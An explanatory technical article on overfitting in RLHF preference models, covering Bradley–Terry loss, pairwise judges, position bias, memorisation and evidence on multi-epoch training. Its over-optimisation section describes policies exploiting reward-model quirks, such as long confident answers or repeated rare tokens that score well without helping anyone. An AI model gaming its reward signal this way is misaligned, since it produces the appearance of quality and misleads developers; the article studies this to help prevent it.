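# Overfitting to training artifacts in preference model fine-tuning

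## What is a preference model, and what counts as overfitting in one?

A preference model is a language model trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard part of training chat assistants. In RLHF, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human choices between pairs of answers and train a preference model on those choices. Finally, they adjust the first model so that the preference model scores its answers highly. Developers collect these choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they like better. From a limited number of choices, the preference model learns to predict which text people would prefer in pairs that nobody has compared.

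A preference model with a billion or more weights can fit its training comparisons in more than one way. It can learn what makes people like an answer, which carries over to new pairs. It can also learn accidental patterns in the training set, such as the position where the preferred answer usually appeared, or memorize the outcomes of particular comparisons. Either one raises its score on the training set but doesn't help on other data, and can hurt.

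### One comparison, from record to loss

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the assistant produces two answers. One is "six minutes from the boil, then cold water". The other is that eggs are a popular breakfast and cooking times vary. The person picks the first. The training record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice, and usually not how close the choice was.

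The usual way to learn from such records is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, after which the probability depends only on the difference between two scores:

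P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. To get the scores, developers take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into a single number. They run the model on the prompt with the chosen answer, run it again on the prompt with the rejected answer, and compute the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small:

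loss = −log σ(margin)

If the six-minute answer scores 1.7 and the breakfast answer 0.7, the margin is 1. The model then gives the recorded choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If they were swapped, the margin would be −1 and the loss 1.31. Each training step adjusts the weights to widen the margin. At a margin of 1, the slope of the loss has a magnitude of about 0.27, equal to the probability the model gives to the rejected answer. At a margin of 5, both the loss and the slope's magnitude are about 0.007. Neither ever reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margin on comparisons the model already gets right.

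Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so a model can lower its loss for a long time without getting one more comparison right. The scores have no absolute meaning, since adding 100 to all of them changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatment of deep-learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. It concludes that because the raw score doesn't measure usefulness, developers have to test a reward model on comparisons outside its training set and also check its calibration and downstream effects.

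### One text at a time, or both at once

The model in the egg example is a reward model, which scores each text separately and picks the one with the higher score. The other common design is the pairwise judge, which takes both texts in one input and picks the better one. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls these two designs "pointwise" and "pairwise". Terminology varies widely, and some researchers use "preference model" only for the pairwise kind.

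*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two designs. Its pairwise judge receives a string containing an instruction, the prompt, the first answer and the second answer, and continues it with "A" if the first answer is better or "B" if the second is. The loss is the negative log of the probability the judge gives to the correct letter. When only these two letters are possible, the arithmetic hardly changes, except that the difference between the model's raw outputs for "A" and "B" replaces the margin. A probability of 0.73 on the correct letter again gives a loss of 0.31.

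A reward model scores one answer at a time, so an answer gets the same score whichever slot it occupied in the file, and if the probability of one answer winning is 0.73, the probability of the other winning is 0.27 by construction. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) assumes this consistency as a mathematical condition on its pairwise model, but nothing enforces it in an ordinary language model that takes both answers as input. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order of the answers moved one seven-billion-parameter judge between 75.8 and 29.6 on an instruction-following benchmark. *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports the same kind of inconsistency in judges of generated images, with smaller models faring worse. It also objects that comparing every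 pair among eight candidates takes 28 judgements, or 56 in both orders, while a reward model needs eight scores.

In return, the pairwise judge can represent patterns that scores cannot. Suppose the records have answer A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. No three scores fit all of these results, so a reward model gets at most two of the three comparisons right however long it trains, while a pairwise judge can get all three. Munos and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the majority preferences of a group can form a cycle even when no single member's do. But a pairwise judge can also fit a cycle that was created by a recording error.

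Wang and colleagues nonetheless think that the reward model is more prone to overfitting than the judge. They trained both designs on subsets of 400,000 and 40,000 comparisons from a public collection. The reward model did better on 1,000 test comparisons from the same collection, and the judge did better on 3,000 from a different benchmark. Their explanation is that scoring a single text is easy to learn to fit closely, while processing an instruction and two answers in one sequence is a harder and noisier task. They call the result preliminary. It bears more on transfer to new sources of data than on overfitting in the strict sense, which would reduce accuracy on fresh comparisons from the same source, where the reward model did better.

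### Three accidents of a training set

A training artifact is a pattern in the training set that predicts its labels but carries no information about which text is better. The discussion below focuses on three kinds, and the egg comparison can illustrate each.

Swap direction is which answer comes first. If a data-processing script puts the preferred answer first in every record, a pairwise judge that always outputs "A" will have perfect training accuracy. A reward model cannot learn this artifact because its input does not include position.

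Chunk ordering is the order in which pieces of a text, or groups of related comparisons, appear in an input or reach the model during training. Suppose a person ranks four answers to the egg question. The ranking yields six comparisons, which the file stores in a row, starting with the three that the top answer wins. Anyone who knows this order can predict the second and third outcomes from the first. Neither design receives a comparison's position in the file as an input, so this ordering can affect the model only through the sequence of weight updates. But the order of paragraphs within an answer is part of the text, so both designs can respond to it.

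Label noise occurs when a recorded preference differs from the one it was meant to record. For example, a person may prefer one answer but tap the wrong button, so the other is recorded as the winner. No sensible rule about answers would predict that label, so a model that fits it has most likely learned details of those particular texts.

A reward model can learn to give a high score to one specific answer or to a string inside it. For example, *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) describes a reward model that came to associate a positive reward only with certain sensitive file paths. A reward model's scores don't depend on the order in which the answers are presented, and anything it learns about the prompt alone cancels out when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's, because both answers share the same prompt.

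### Memorisation, and when it becomes overfitting

An epoch is one full pass through the training set. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train reward models for only one epoch to avoid overfitting. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. Training accuracy is the share of training comparisons on which the model's choice matches the recorded one. Held-out accuracy is the same share for comparisons kept out of training. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus held-out accuracy at the same checkpoint.

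Some invented figures show why the gap alone settles little:

| Checkpoint | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After epoch 1 | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| After epoch 2 | 88% | 72% | 16 points |
| After epoch 3 | 97% | 67% | 30 points |

The gap widens at both steps. Between the first and second checkpoints, however, the model also got better at comparisons it had never encountered, and a developer who stopped at the first sign of a widening gap would have kept the worse model. Overfitting, in the sense that matters here, is what happens between the second and third: training accuracy rises while held-out accuracy falls. (Held-out labels contain mistakes too, so 100% is not a realistic target for the middle column.)

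Memorisation is a separate notion that applies to single comparisons. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a model's success on a comparison depends on having trained on it. They trained the same one-billion-parameter reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data, with each comparison included in 20 of them. A comparison's memorisation score is the average probability of the recorded choice among models trained on that comparison, minus the average among models that were not. If the egg comparison averages 0.95 with training and 0.60 without, its score is 0.35. Averaged over a whole dataset, the score is in effect the generalisation gap, measured in probabilities instead of percentages correct.

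On both of their datasets of human preferences, most comparisons had a high probability with or without training, and large memorisation scores were rare. A large score is not necessarily bad. Verhoeven and colleagues point to earlier work in which memorisation helps a model on new data, and to cases where learning is impossible without it. For instance, a training set may contain only one comparison in which a one-word answer rightly beats a paragraph. A model cannot learn a rule for this case from the rest of the data, but memorising it may help with similar comparisons later without making the model worse elsewhere.

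Verhoeven and colleagues argue that an ideal reward model would reserve memorisation for comparisons where people found the choice close. Their models instead mostly memorised comparisons where people had a strong preference, and features of how the datasets were made: which of 21 chat models had written an answer in one dataset, and which recruitment wave the annotator belonged to in the other. This is direct evidence that reward models memorise training artifacts, though of a different kind from swap direction, chunk ordering or label noise. The evidence is also correlational, as they acknowledge. The features they tested accounted for between a third and two fifths of the variation in memorisation scores, and the individual scores are noisy because each comparison was absent from only five training runs. A smaller rerun with a three-billion-parameter model gave closely matching results.

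### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Over-optimisation, a second failure in RLHF, produces a curve of the same shape and is easy to confuse with overfitting. It happens after the preference model is finished, when developers hold that model fixed and train another language model, the policy, to produce answers that score well on it. The policy's measured reward keeps climbing, while the real quality of its answers improves for a time and then declines. Lambert distinguishes the two failures by what the diverging curves measure, which in overfitting is the same task on different data. In over-optimisation, the policy really does get better at earning high scores from the preference model, but those scores don't fully capture what developers want. His examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone.

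Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) traced the second kind of curve on four datasets in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used a large "golden" preference model as a stand-in for the truth, trained a smaller one on its labels, and trained policies against the smaller one. As the policies drifted further from their starting point, their win rate, as judged by the golden model, rose and then fell. The smaller model did not change while this happened, and Tang and colleagues had stopped training their preference models roughly when accuracy on held-out comparisons levelled off. So a policy can over-optimise against a preference model that is not past its peak, and a decline in the policy is poor evidence that the preference model was overfitted.

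Lambert reproduces a plot from a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a preference dataset in half and trained a "train" preference model on one half and a "test" preference model on the other. The plot shows one policy's reward under these two fixed preference models. The curves diverge at around 150,000 training samples, and at a glance they can be mistaken for training and held-out accuracy.

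The two failures are linked in practice, because a policy can exploit whatever a preference model has wrongly learned. Lambert lists overfitting in the reward model among the possible sources of over-optimisation, and mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model's training gave those tokens high scores. Tang and colleagues randomised the order of the answers while training their pairwise judges, but some position bias remained, and policies trained against a single ordering readily exploited it. They then ran each judge on both orders and used the difference between the two results.

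## What happens to held-out accuracy when training runs for more than one epoch?

Held-out accuracy falls in some preference models and stays roughly level in others. Most developers stop after one epoch, so they don't learn which would happen with their model. The evidence for stopping there comes from a small number of reports, most only a sentence or two long. Some are about the loss on held-out comparisons, which can get worse while accuracy does not.

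### Where the one-epoch rule comes from

Concern about repeating training data predates the rule. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in training language models on human choices, describes several attempts to make the reward model and the policy share one network. The researchers had at most 60,000 samples for the reward model and two million episodes for the policy. Keeping the shared network good at both tasks required many passes over the 60,000 samples, which led to overfitting, so they kept two networks.

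The usual source for the one-epoch rule is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model with six billion parameters for a single epoch on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. Changing the learning rate (the size of each weight update) by up to 50% made little difference, but training for several epochs quickly overfitted the model, with "obvious deterioration in the validation loss". They give no figures for this and don't mention accuracy in that passage.

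Later papers have cited this observation more often than they have independently tested it. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) takes it as a starting point and reproduces the effect in smaller models. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) cites Zhu and colleagues and reports the same effect in a much larger model. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how reward models come to favour long answers, credits the one-epoch rule to "prior work", and *D2PO* (2024), which is about updating reward models while the policy trains, repeats that sentence almost word for word. Both papers add that some of their models took more than one epoch to converge and were trained for longer.

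*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a 111-billion-parameter language model, makes the strongest and most recent of these claims. It describes reward models as prone to heavy memorisation, which causes a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch". Cohere therefore split its training into two stages on different data.

### The reports side by side

| Report | What they trained | Epochs | Measure | Result | Form of the evidence |
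|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Reward model, 6 billion parameters, rankings for 33,000 prompts | One against several | Validation loss | Clearly worse | A sentence |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward model, 70 billion parameters, 6,766 comparisons | One against more than one | Validation loss; accuracy on a separate benchmark | Both worse | A sentence |
| Wang and colleagues | Pairwise judge, same size, written justifications for the same kind of comparison | One against two | Not named | Minimal change | A sentence |
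| Cohere | Reward model used in developing Command A | One against two | "Performance" | Collapse | A sentence |
| Zhu and colleagues | Reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, chat answers | Several | Test loss and accuracy | Worse after one to two epochs | Curves |
| Zhu and colleagues | The same three sizes, summaries | Several | Test loss and accuracy | No significant drop in accuracy | Curves |
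| *A Long Way to Go* | Reward models, datasets of 18,000 to 100,000 comparisons | Five | Held-out accuracy | No significant drop | A sentence |
| *D2PO* | Reward models, 1,600 comparisons at the start | Up to five | Held-out evaluation | Chosen checkpoints usually from epochs one to three | A sentence |

The choice of measure matters a good deal when reading these rows, because loss can rise even when accuracy does not fall. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 held-out comparisons right after one epoch, each with a margin of 1, and 30 wrong, each with a margin of −1. Its average loss is 0.61. If a second epoch triples every margin without changing its sign, the loss is about 0.05 on each correct comparison and 3.05 on each wrong one, so the average rises to 0.95. Accuracy is still 70%, but the loss is now worse than the 0.69 that guessing would give. Even if the second epoch had also corrected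 two of the mistakes, raising accuracy to 72%, the average loss would have risen to 0.89.

The InstructGPT result is about loss, so it doesn't establish that accuracy fell, though it may well have. In the same work, a worsening validation loss was a poor guide to the quality of a model's output. Before any preference training, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers that people had written. Validation loss got worse after one epoch, but they trained the models for 16 because the extra epochs improved the ratings that both the reward model and people gave the output. This is only an analogy for preference models, since the loss here measured how well language models predicted written text.

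A higher loss still matters. In the worked example, the model became far too confident in its mistakes, and policy training uses the size of the scores as well as their order. A developer could therefore reasonably prefer the earlier checkpoint even if the two are equally accurate.

### Where accuracy fell

The experiments by Zhu and colleagues are the most useful because the team ran the same procedure on two datasets and plotted the results. Their main dataset was HH, a public collection of human comparisons of chat answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They replaced the human labels with labels sampled from a reward model with six billion parameters. If that model gave an answer an 80% chance of winning, they recorded that answer as the winner with 80% probability. They then trained three smaller reward models on the new labels and evaluated them every 100 updates. With the ordinary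 loss, the models began to overfit after one to two epochs.

They repeated this on TL;DR, a collection of comparisons between summaries, with the same settings, including the models, loss and learning rate. They write that test accuracy dropped significantly on HH but not on TL;DR. The number of epochs alone therefore cannot explain both results.

Because the labels are synthetic, the result is limited as evidence about human preference data. Knowing the probability behind each label makes the experiment cleaner, but synthetic labels leave out errors particular to human annotators, such as always preferring the longer answer or no longer reading carefully late in the day. Human errors may not be spread over the close comparisons as regularly as the experiment's chance reversals are.

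Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with 70 billion parameters on 6,766 human-labeled comparisons, after filtering out pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much. Training for more than one epoch led to "drastically higher validation loss" and lower accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 tasks. In each task, the model has to score a chosen answer above a rejected one.

However, RewardBench doesn't come from the same source as the training comparisons, so the lower scores may reflect poorer transfer rather than overfitting in the strict sense. Wang and colleagues did have a validation set of 352 held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, but they report only the loss on it. A set that small would have been little help in detecting modest changes in accuracy anyway, since the standard error at 80% accuracy is about two percentage points.

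InstructGPT also reports how repetition within a single epoch affects accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the model could receive up to eight updates on the same answer in one pass, and it overfitted in that pass. They then put all the comparisons from a prompt into the same batch, so that each answer contributed to one update. The model stopped overfitting, and validation accuracy and loss both improved a lot. Grouping also changes what each update contains, so repetition may not explain the whole improvement. But the result is evidence that repeating answers lowered validation accuracy, which the remark about several epochs doesn't provide.

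How often a model trains on a text in one epoch depends on how many comparisons include that text. One epoch over 36 shuffled comparisons of nine answers uses each answer eight times. With isolated pairs, where each text appears in only one comparison, two epochs use each text only twice.

### Where it did not

*A Long Way to Go* has the longest run with a reported accuracy. It trained reward models for five epochs and notes that evaluation accuracy had not dropped significantly by the end. The researchers used these models only to analyze how individual comparisons behave during training. They normally trained until evaluation accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. The reward models came from three datasets, with 100,000 training comparisons from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, 18,000 from WebGPT (answers to questions, with web sources) and 40,000 from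 RLCD, a dataset of machine-generated preferences.

"Significantly" leaves room for a small decline. WebGPT had 1,600 evaluation comparisons, and an accuracy of about two thirds on a set that size has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a collapse in accuracy, but a decline of about one point could go unnoticed.

*D2PO* started its reward models on 1,600 comparisons, trained for up to five epochs, and kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out data. That checkpoint usually came from the first three epochs. This is weak evidence about longer training, because the choice of checkpoint doesn't show how held-out performance changed afterward. It does show that performance can peak after the first epoch when the dataset is small, so following the one-epoch rule there would sometimes have meant stopping too early.

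Even when held-out accuracy doesn't fall, extra epochs may not improve it much. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that doubling the amount of training data raised the validation accuracy of its reward models by about 1.1%. Repeating old comparisons is unlikely to teach a model more than the same number of new ones would. If that holds, the likely gain from a second epoch on a similar dataset is about one percentage point at best. The one-epoch rule would then be sensible even for a developer who doubts that accuracy falls, because a second epoch would add little and might reduce accuracy considerably.

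Held-out accuracy also has a low ceiling. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some of those annotators predicted the same annotators' preferences with about 72% accuracy. A model that reaches that level in one epoch has little room to improve, so any large change from further training would be a decline. More epochs can help more when the dataset has clearer preferences or is so small that one epoch leaves the model undertrained.

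A flat accuracy curve is also not enough to predict how policies trained against the reward model will perform. On TL;DR, Zhu and colleagues compared reward models trained with the ordinary loss to models trained with their own method, which gradually replaces the recorded labels with the model's predictions. The differences in loss and accuracy were small, but the policies trained against the two kinds of model ended up with significantly different rewards.

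### What might explain the split

Dataset size alone doesn't explain why the results differ, although a small dataset should be easier to memorise. Accuracy on a benchmark got worse after one epoch on 6,766 comparisons, but models trained on 1,600 sometimes did best in their second or third epoch. *A Long Way to Go* reports no significant drop with datasets in the tens of thousands. InstructGPT's validation loss got worse even though its 33,000 prompts yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before ties were removed. Cohere reports the worst outcome of all. It used about four million comparisons in one stage and 350,000 in the other, but doesn't say which data the failed second epoch used. Each of these teams also used different models, texts and annotators, which could hide a real effect of dataset size.

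The learning rate doesn't explain the difference any better. Wang and colleagues tried rates between one and three millionths, the lowest among these reward-model runs, and their benchmark scores still got worse. Zhu and colleagues used ten millionths and found a drop on HH but no significant drop on TL;DR. *A Long Way to Go* used the same rate with very small batches, so its models probably went through many more updates per epoch. Wang and colleagues' model, with batches of 128, had only about 53 updates in its first epoch. If a higher learning rate or more updates were the main cause, *A Long Way to Go* should have reported the larger drop.

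The effect of the number of trained weights is harder to judge. Zhu and colleagues' three models differ in size by a factor of 24, and their results on HH and TL;DR vary more with the dataset than with model size. However, all three have far more weights than training comparisons. LoRA would change the number of trained weights more, because it leaves the original language model fixed and trains only small matrices added to it. It is plausible that this slows memorisation. Testing this would require training the same model on the same comparisons with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, then tracking held-out accuracy over several epochs. Comparing one team's LoRA run with another team's full fine-tuning would mix the effect of LoRA with the other differences between the runs.

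The evidence for the training objective is better, because Wang and colleagues varied it within one project. Their models all started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, and their data came from the same prompts and answers. They trained an ordinary reward model, regression models that predict the helpfulness rating people gave each answer, and a pairwise judge that writes a comparison of two answers before naming the better one. The ordinary reward model got worse after one epoch, while the judge barely changed between one epoch and two. They trained the regression models for two epochs, following an earlier recipe, and report no comparison with one epoch.

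They also trained a finished regression model for one more epoch with the Bradley–Terry loss. In total, the network was trained on the same prompts and answers about three times, twice with ratings and once with preferences. The regression model had scored 93.0 on RewardBench. After the extra epoch, three variants of the loss gave scores of 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, while reward models trained with those losses from scratch scored 91.5 to 92.7. Differences this small mean little on a benchmark of 2,985 tasks, but there is no sign of a collapse, so repeating the texts was evidently not enough to cause one. Unlike this run, the failed run repeated the same recorded preferences under the same loss.

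The judge's results support the same conclusion. Its training set contained up to three written justifications for each pair of answers, plus copies with the two answers in the opposite order, so the same pair could appear six times in one epoch. Here too, what the model had to learn from the repeated texts varied. Leaving out the extra justifications lowered its RewardBench score from 88.1 to 86.1.

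The logistic loss doesn't by itself cause a peak at one epoch. Wang and colleagues also used their comparisons for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, using a loss of the same logistic form as the reward model's. They tried one, two and three epochs, and two worked best. However, they also used a learning rate about ten times lower, and a policy isn't a preference model.

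Finally, results from Zhu and colleagues' method suggest that fixed labels contribute to overfitting. On HH, its test loss kept falling until training converged, while the ordinary method overfitted on the same data. However, at the end of each epoch, their implementation returns to the checkpoint that did best on a validation set. That step alone would keep test loss from rising very far, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the changed labels.

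The dataset and the objective are the best-supported explanations for the split, because each has at least one comparison within a single project. Data size and learning rate have only comparisons between projects, and those are inconsistent.

### A gradual fall or a cliff?

Moderate evidence supports a gradual fall in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' experiment on HH is direct evidence of a decline. They place its start between one and two epochs, which suggests that it isn't tied to the exact moment when the data repeat. Wang and colleagues' benchmark scores are also consistent with a gradual fall. The summaries in TL;DR and the five-epoch runs in *A Long Way to Go* are evidence against it. Overall, the evidence suggests that accuracy can decline within two epochs under ordinary conditions, but that it often doesn't decline enough to notice.

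The evidence for a sharp drop in accuracy is much weaker. It rests on Cohere's sentence, which gives no number and doesn't name a measure. There is no particular reason to doubt the sentence, since Cohere trains reward models on a large scale and organised this one's training around the problem. But a collapse in "performance" could mean that accuracy fell by five percentage points or by thirty, or that the loss jumped. Wang and colleagues use "drastically" to describe validation loss, and in the example above the loss rose by more than half while accuracy stayed the same.

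The usual practice of testing only at the end of each epoch also makes a sudden drop in accuracy hard to detect. Suppose a developer measures 70% accuracy at the end of the first epoch and 64% at the end of the second. The model may have lost a little accuracy with every update, or it may have lost all six points in the first few updates after the data began to repeat. To tell which happened, the developer would have to test checkpoints from within the second epoch. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every ten updates, about five per epoch, which would have been enough to plot a rough curve, but they published only their conclusion.

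Learning-rate schedules also make one-epoch and two-epoch runs harder to compare. Ouyang and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve to 10% of its starting value at the end of training. If a developer stretches that schedule over two epochs, the rate is at 55% of its starting value when the first epoch ends, rather than 10%. The two runs therefore differ before any comparison is repeated, which may explain some of the difference between their final scores. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the rate constant after a short warm-up, so their second epoch simply continued the first.

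## How does a model learn which position wins instead of which answer is better?

If the position of the winning answer, first or second, follows a pattern in the training set, a pairwise judge can lower its loss by learning that pattern without comparing the answers. Reward models avoid this risk because they score each answer separately. Developers accept it because a judge that reads both answers together is more expressive. Tang and colleagues suggest that this helped their preference models classify pairs better than policies of the same size, but they did not test a reward model for comparison.

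### The pull of a slot

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, describe judges' verdicts with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that has a term for position. Leaving aside their further terms for length and model family, the formula is:

P(first answer wins) = σ(γ·d + β)

Here d is the first answer's quality minus the second's, and the sensitivity γ is how strongly that difference affects the judge's choice. β is the judge's bias toward the first position, and it is negative when the judge favours the second. The sum in the brackets is the log-odds of the first answer, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. No single weight in a language model corresponds to β, so the formula describes only the judge's outputs.

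Suppose the winner comes first in 65% of the training pairs. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 65% in training but 50% on a balanced test, where winners come first half the time. If the judge ignores the texts, its training loss is lowest when β is log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. Its loss is then 0.65 in training and 0.74 on the balanced test, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip.

This β is easy to learn. The slope of the loss with respect to β is the average probability that the judge gives to the first slot, minus the share of pairs that the first slot won. For an unbiased judge, the slope starts at 50% minus 65%, or -15 percentage points, so training raises β. Every pair has a first slot, so almost every batch pushes β upward until the average probability reaches 65%, but learning what makes a good answer about eggs helps with only a few other pairs.

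A real judge also learns from the texts, so position mostly affects its choice in close comparisons. Suppose the texts correctly predict the recorded winner 88% of the time in half of the pairs (γ·d is 2 in favour of one answer) and 60% of the time in the other half (0.4). With β at zero, the judge is right 74% of the time however the pairs are ordered. With β at 0.62, it still follows the texts in the clear pairs but picks the first answer in every close one. Its accuracy rises to about 77% on the skewed data and falls to 69% on a balanced test.

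Held-out pairs from the same skewed file would also give 77%, so a general bias toward one position need not widen the generalisation gap. Strictly speaking, the bias is not overfitting, because the pattern holds on new data from the same source, although it fails when the order changes.

A judge can also be biased toward a position before training starts. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) asked six open-weight language models to grade texts by choosing from a list of five score descriptions, and varied the order of the list. On a set of news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first description 28% of the time and Gemma-3-27B chose the last one 31% of the time, compared with 20% for an even spread. GPT-OSS-120B came close to an even spread. These figures are for scores in a list and don't carry over to pairs of answers, but they show that the direction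 of the bias can differ between models. Training on balanced pairs should weaken an existing bias by moving the judge back toward choosing each position 50% of the time.

### A memory for each pair

If winners stand first in exactly half of the training pairs, the judge has no reason to learn a general preference for one position. But if every pair also keeps its order in every epoch, the judge can memorise the winning position for each pair. In the egg pair, for example, the six-minute answer always comes before the breakfast answer. By the second epoch, the judge may recognise the pair from a few words and output "A" again without comparing the answers. If it does this for every pair, its training accuracy reaches 100%, but it has learned nothing that helps on new pairs.

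Some notation separates the two things a judge can learn. Let f(a, b) be its log-odds for the first slot when answer a stands there and answer b stands second. Any judge's output then splits into two parts:

text part = [f(a, b) − f(b, a)] / 2

slot part = [f(a, b) + f(b, a)] / 2

When the answers swap places, the text part changes sign and the slot part stays the same. Suppose the judge gives the six-minute answer log-odds of 1.6 and the breakfast answer log-odds of 0.2, each when it comes first. The text part is then 0.7 in favour of the six-minute answer, and the slot part is 0.9 in favour of the first slot. Because the slot part is larger, the judge picks whichever answer comes first. In the formula above, the text part is γ·d and the slot part is β for every pair. If the judge also memorizes which slot won in each pair, that adds a slot part that varies between pairs and can average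 zero over the dataset.

When the order is fixed, the training loss depends only on the sum of the two parts. A judge with a text part of 5 and a slot part of 0 has a loss of 0.007 on the egg pair, the same as a judge with a text part of 0 and a slot part of 5.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) works out when comparison data can separate position from quality, for a model that gives each answer its own score and each judge one position effect. The comparisons must connect all the answers and contain a loop around which the position effects don't cancel. One pair shown in both orders is enough to make such a loop. A dataset of isolated pairs, each shown in only one order, has no loops, so a language model trained on it can separate position from quality only through features that different texts share.

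### Four ways to present the pairs

| Design | General pull of a slot | Memory of each pair's winning slot | Memory of which text won | Exposures to each pair per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Learned if winners favour one slot | Possible | Possible | One |
| Both orders included | Pushed toward zero | Pushed toward zero | Possible | Two |
| Order redrawn each epoch | Pushed toward zero | Unreliable from the second epoch | Possible | One |
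| Antisymmetric score | Cancels exactly | Cancels exactly | Possible | One update, two readings |

With a fixed order, the egg pair has the label "A" in every epoch. Many developers would first try shuffling the slots once, before training starts. With 1,600 pairs, the first slot will then usually hold the winner in 47.5% to 52.5% of them, so there is little overall preference for either slot for the model to learn. But each pair still keeps the same order, and therefore the same label, in every epoch.

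If the file includes both orders, the egg pair appears once with the label "A" and once with "B". A judge with a text part of 5 and no slot part has a loss of 0.007 on both copies. A judge with a slot part of 5 and no text part has a loss of 0.007 on one copy and 5.007 on the other. For any given text part, the average loss over the two copies is lowest when the slot part is zero.

The cost is that each epoch now presents every pair twice, so two epochs give the judge four chances to memorise that the six-minute answer won. Repeated answers were enough to overfit the InstructGPT reward model within one epoch, though NVIDIA's pairwise judge, which also trained on both orders, barely changed in a second. (Swapped copies also have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data.)

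A developer can redraw the order by flipping a coin for each pair at the start of every epoch. The first epoch is the same as with a single shuffle, so the two designs differ only once pairs repeat. In the second epoch, the slot that the judge memorized is right for about half of the pairs, which is no better than guessing. By chance, half of the pairs still keep the same order through two epochs, and one in 16 keeps it through five. Reversing every pair in every second epoch would avoid this and balance the orders exactly after two epochs, without adding exposures.

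The antisymmetric score is the text part itself. The judge reads the pair in both orders, and the developer computes:

s(a, b) = [f(a, b) − f(b, a)] / 2

The probability that a wins is σ(s(a, b)). For a judge that follows the formula above, s(a, b) = [(γ·d + β) − (−γ·d + β)] / 2 = γ·d. The position term cancels, as does any memorized slot preference for that pair. This holds on new pairs too, whereas the other designs train the slot effect away only on the training pairs and rely on that generalizing. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of s, so the probabilities that a wins and that b wins always add up to 1. A reward model's margin, r(a) − r(b), is a special case of s, but s can also represent cyclic preferences, which a reward model cannot.

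If training uses this score, s, the slot part doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't correct it and the developer has to keep running the judge on both orders once it is in use. If training uses a fixed order and the developer computes s only at the end, the slot part still cancels, but s may contain little information about the answers. Once remembering the slot has reduced the loss on the egg pair to 0.007, the loss has almost no slope left to teach the judge about the answers. This algebra doesn't establish how well a judge trained on s would do on new comparisons.

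None of the four designs prevents a judge from memorizing which text won. This memorization belongs to the text part, and it changes sign when the order is reversed, just as a real preference does. Reversing the order of training pairs can therefore show that a judge has memorized which position won, but not that it has memorized which text won.

Reordering the answers also can't repair choices that position influenced. Suppose people saw the answers in random order and picked the first one 65% of the time. Position then determined at least 30% of their choices, and roughly half of those labels are wrong. Reordering the answers afterward evens out how often each position wins but doesn't correct those labels.

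### What swapping changed in trained judges

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) ran an early test of swapping in *JudgeLM* (a different Zhu from the one who studied reward models on HH and TL;DR). They trained seven-billion-parameter judges to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts, with and without copies in which the answers were swapped, and tested them on 5,000 held-out samples. The last three columns below divide the test pairs by what happened when the answers switched positions.

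| Training | Samples | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders | Leaned to the first slot | Leaned to the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swapping | 3,500 | 75.9% | 73.5% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| With swapping | 3,500 | 76.5% | 78.9% | 15.3% | 5.8% |
| No swapping | 10,000 | 78.9% | 78.3% | 17.3% | 4.5% |
| No swapping, explanation before verdict | 3,500 | 75.5% | 74.4% | 15.1% | 10.6% |

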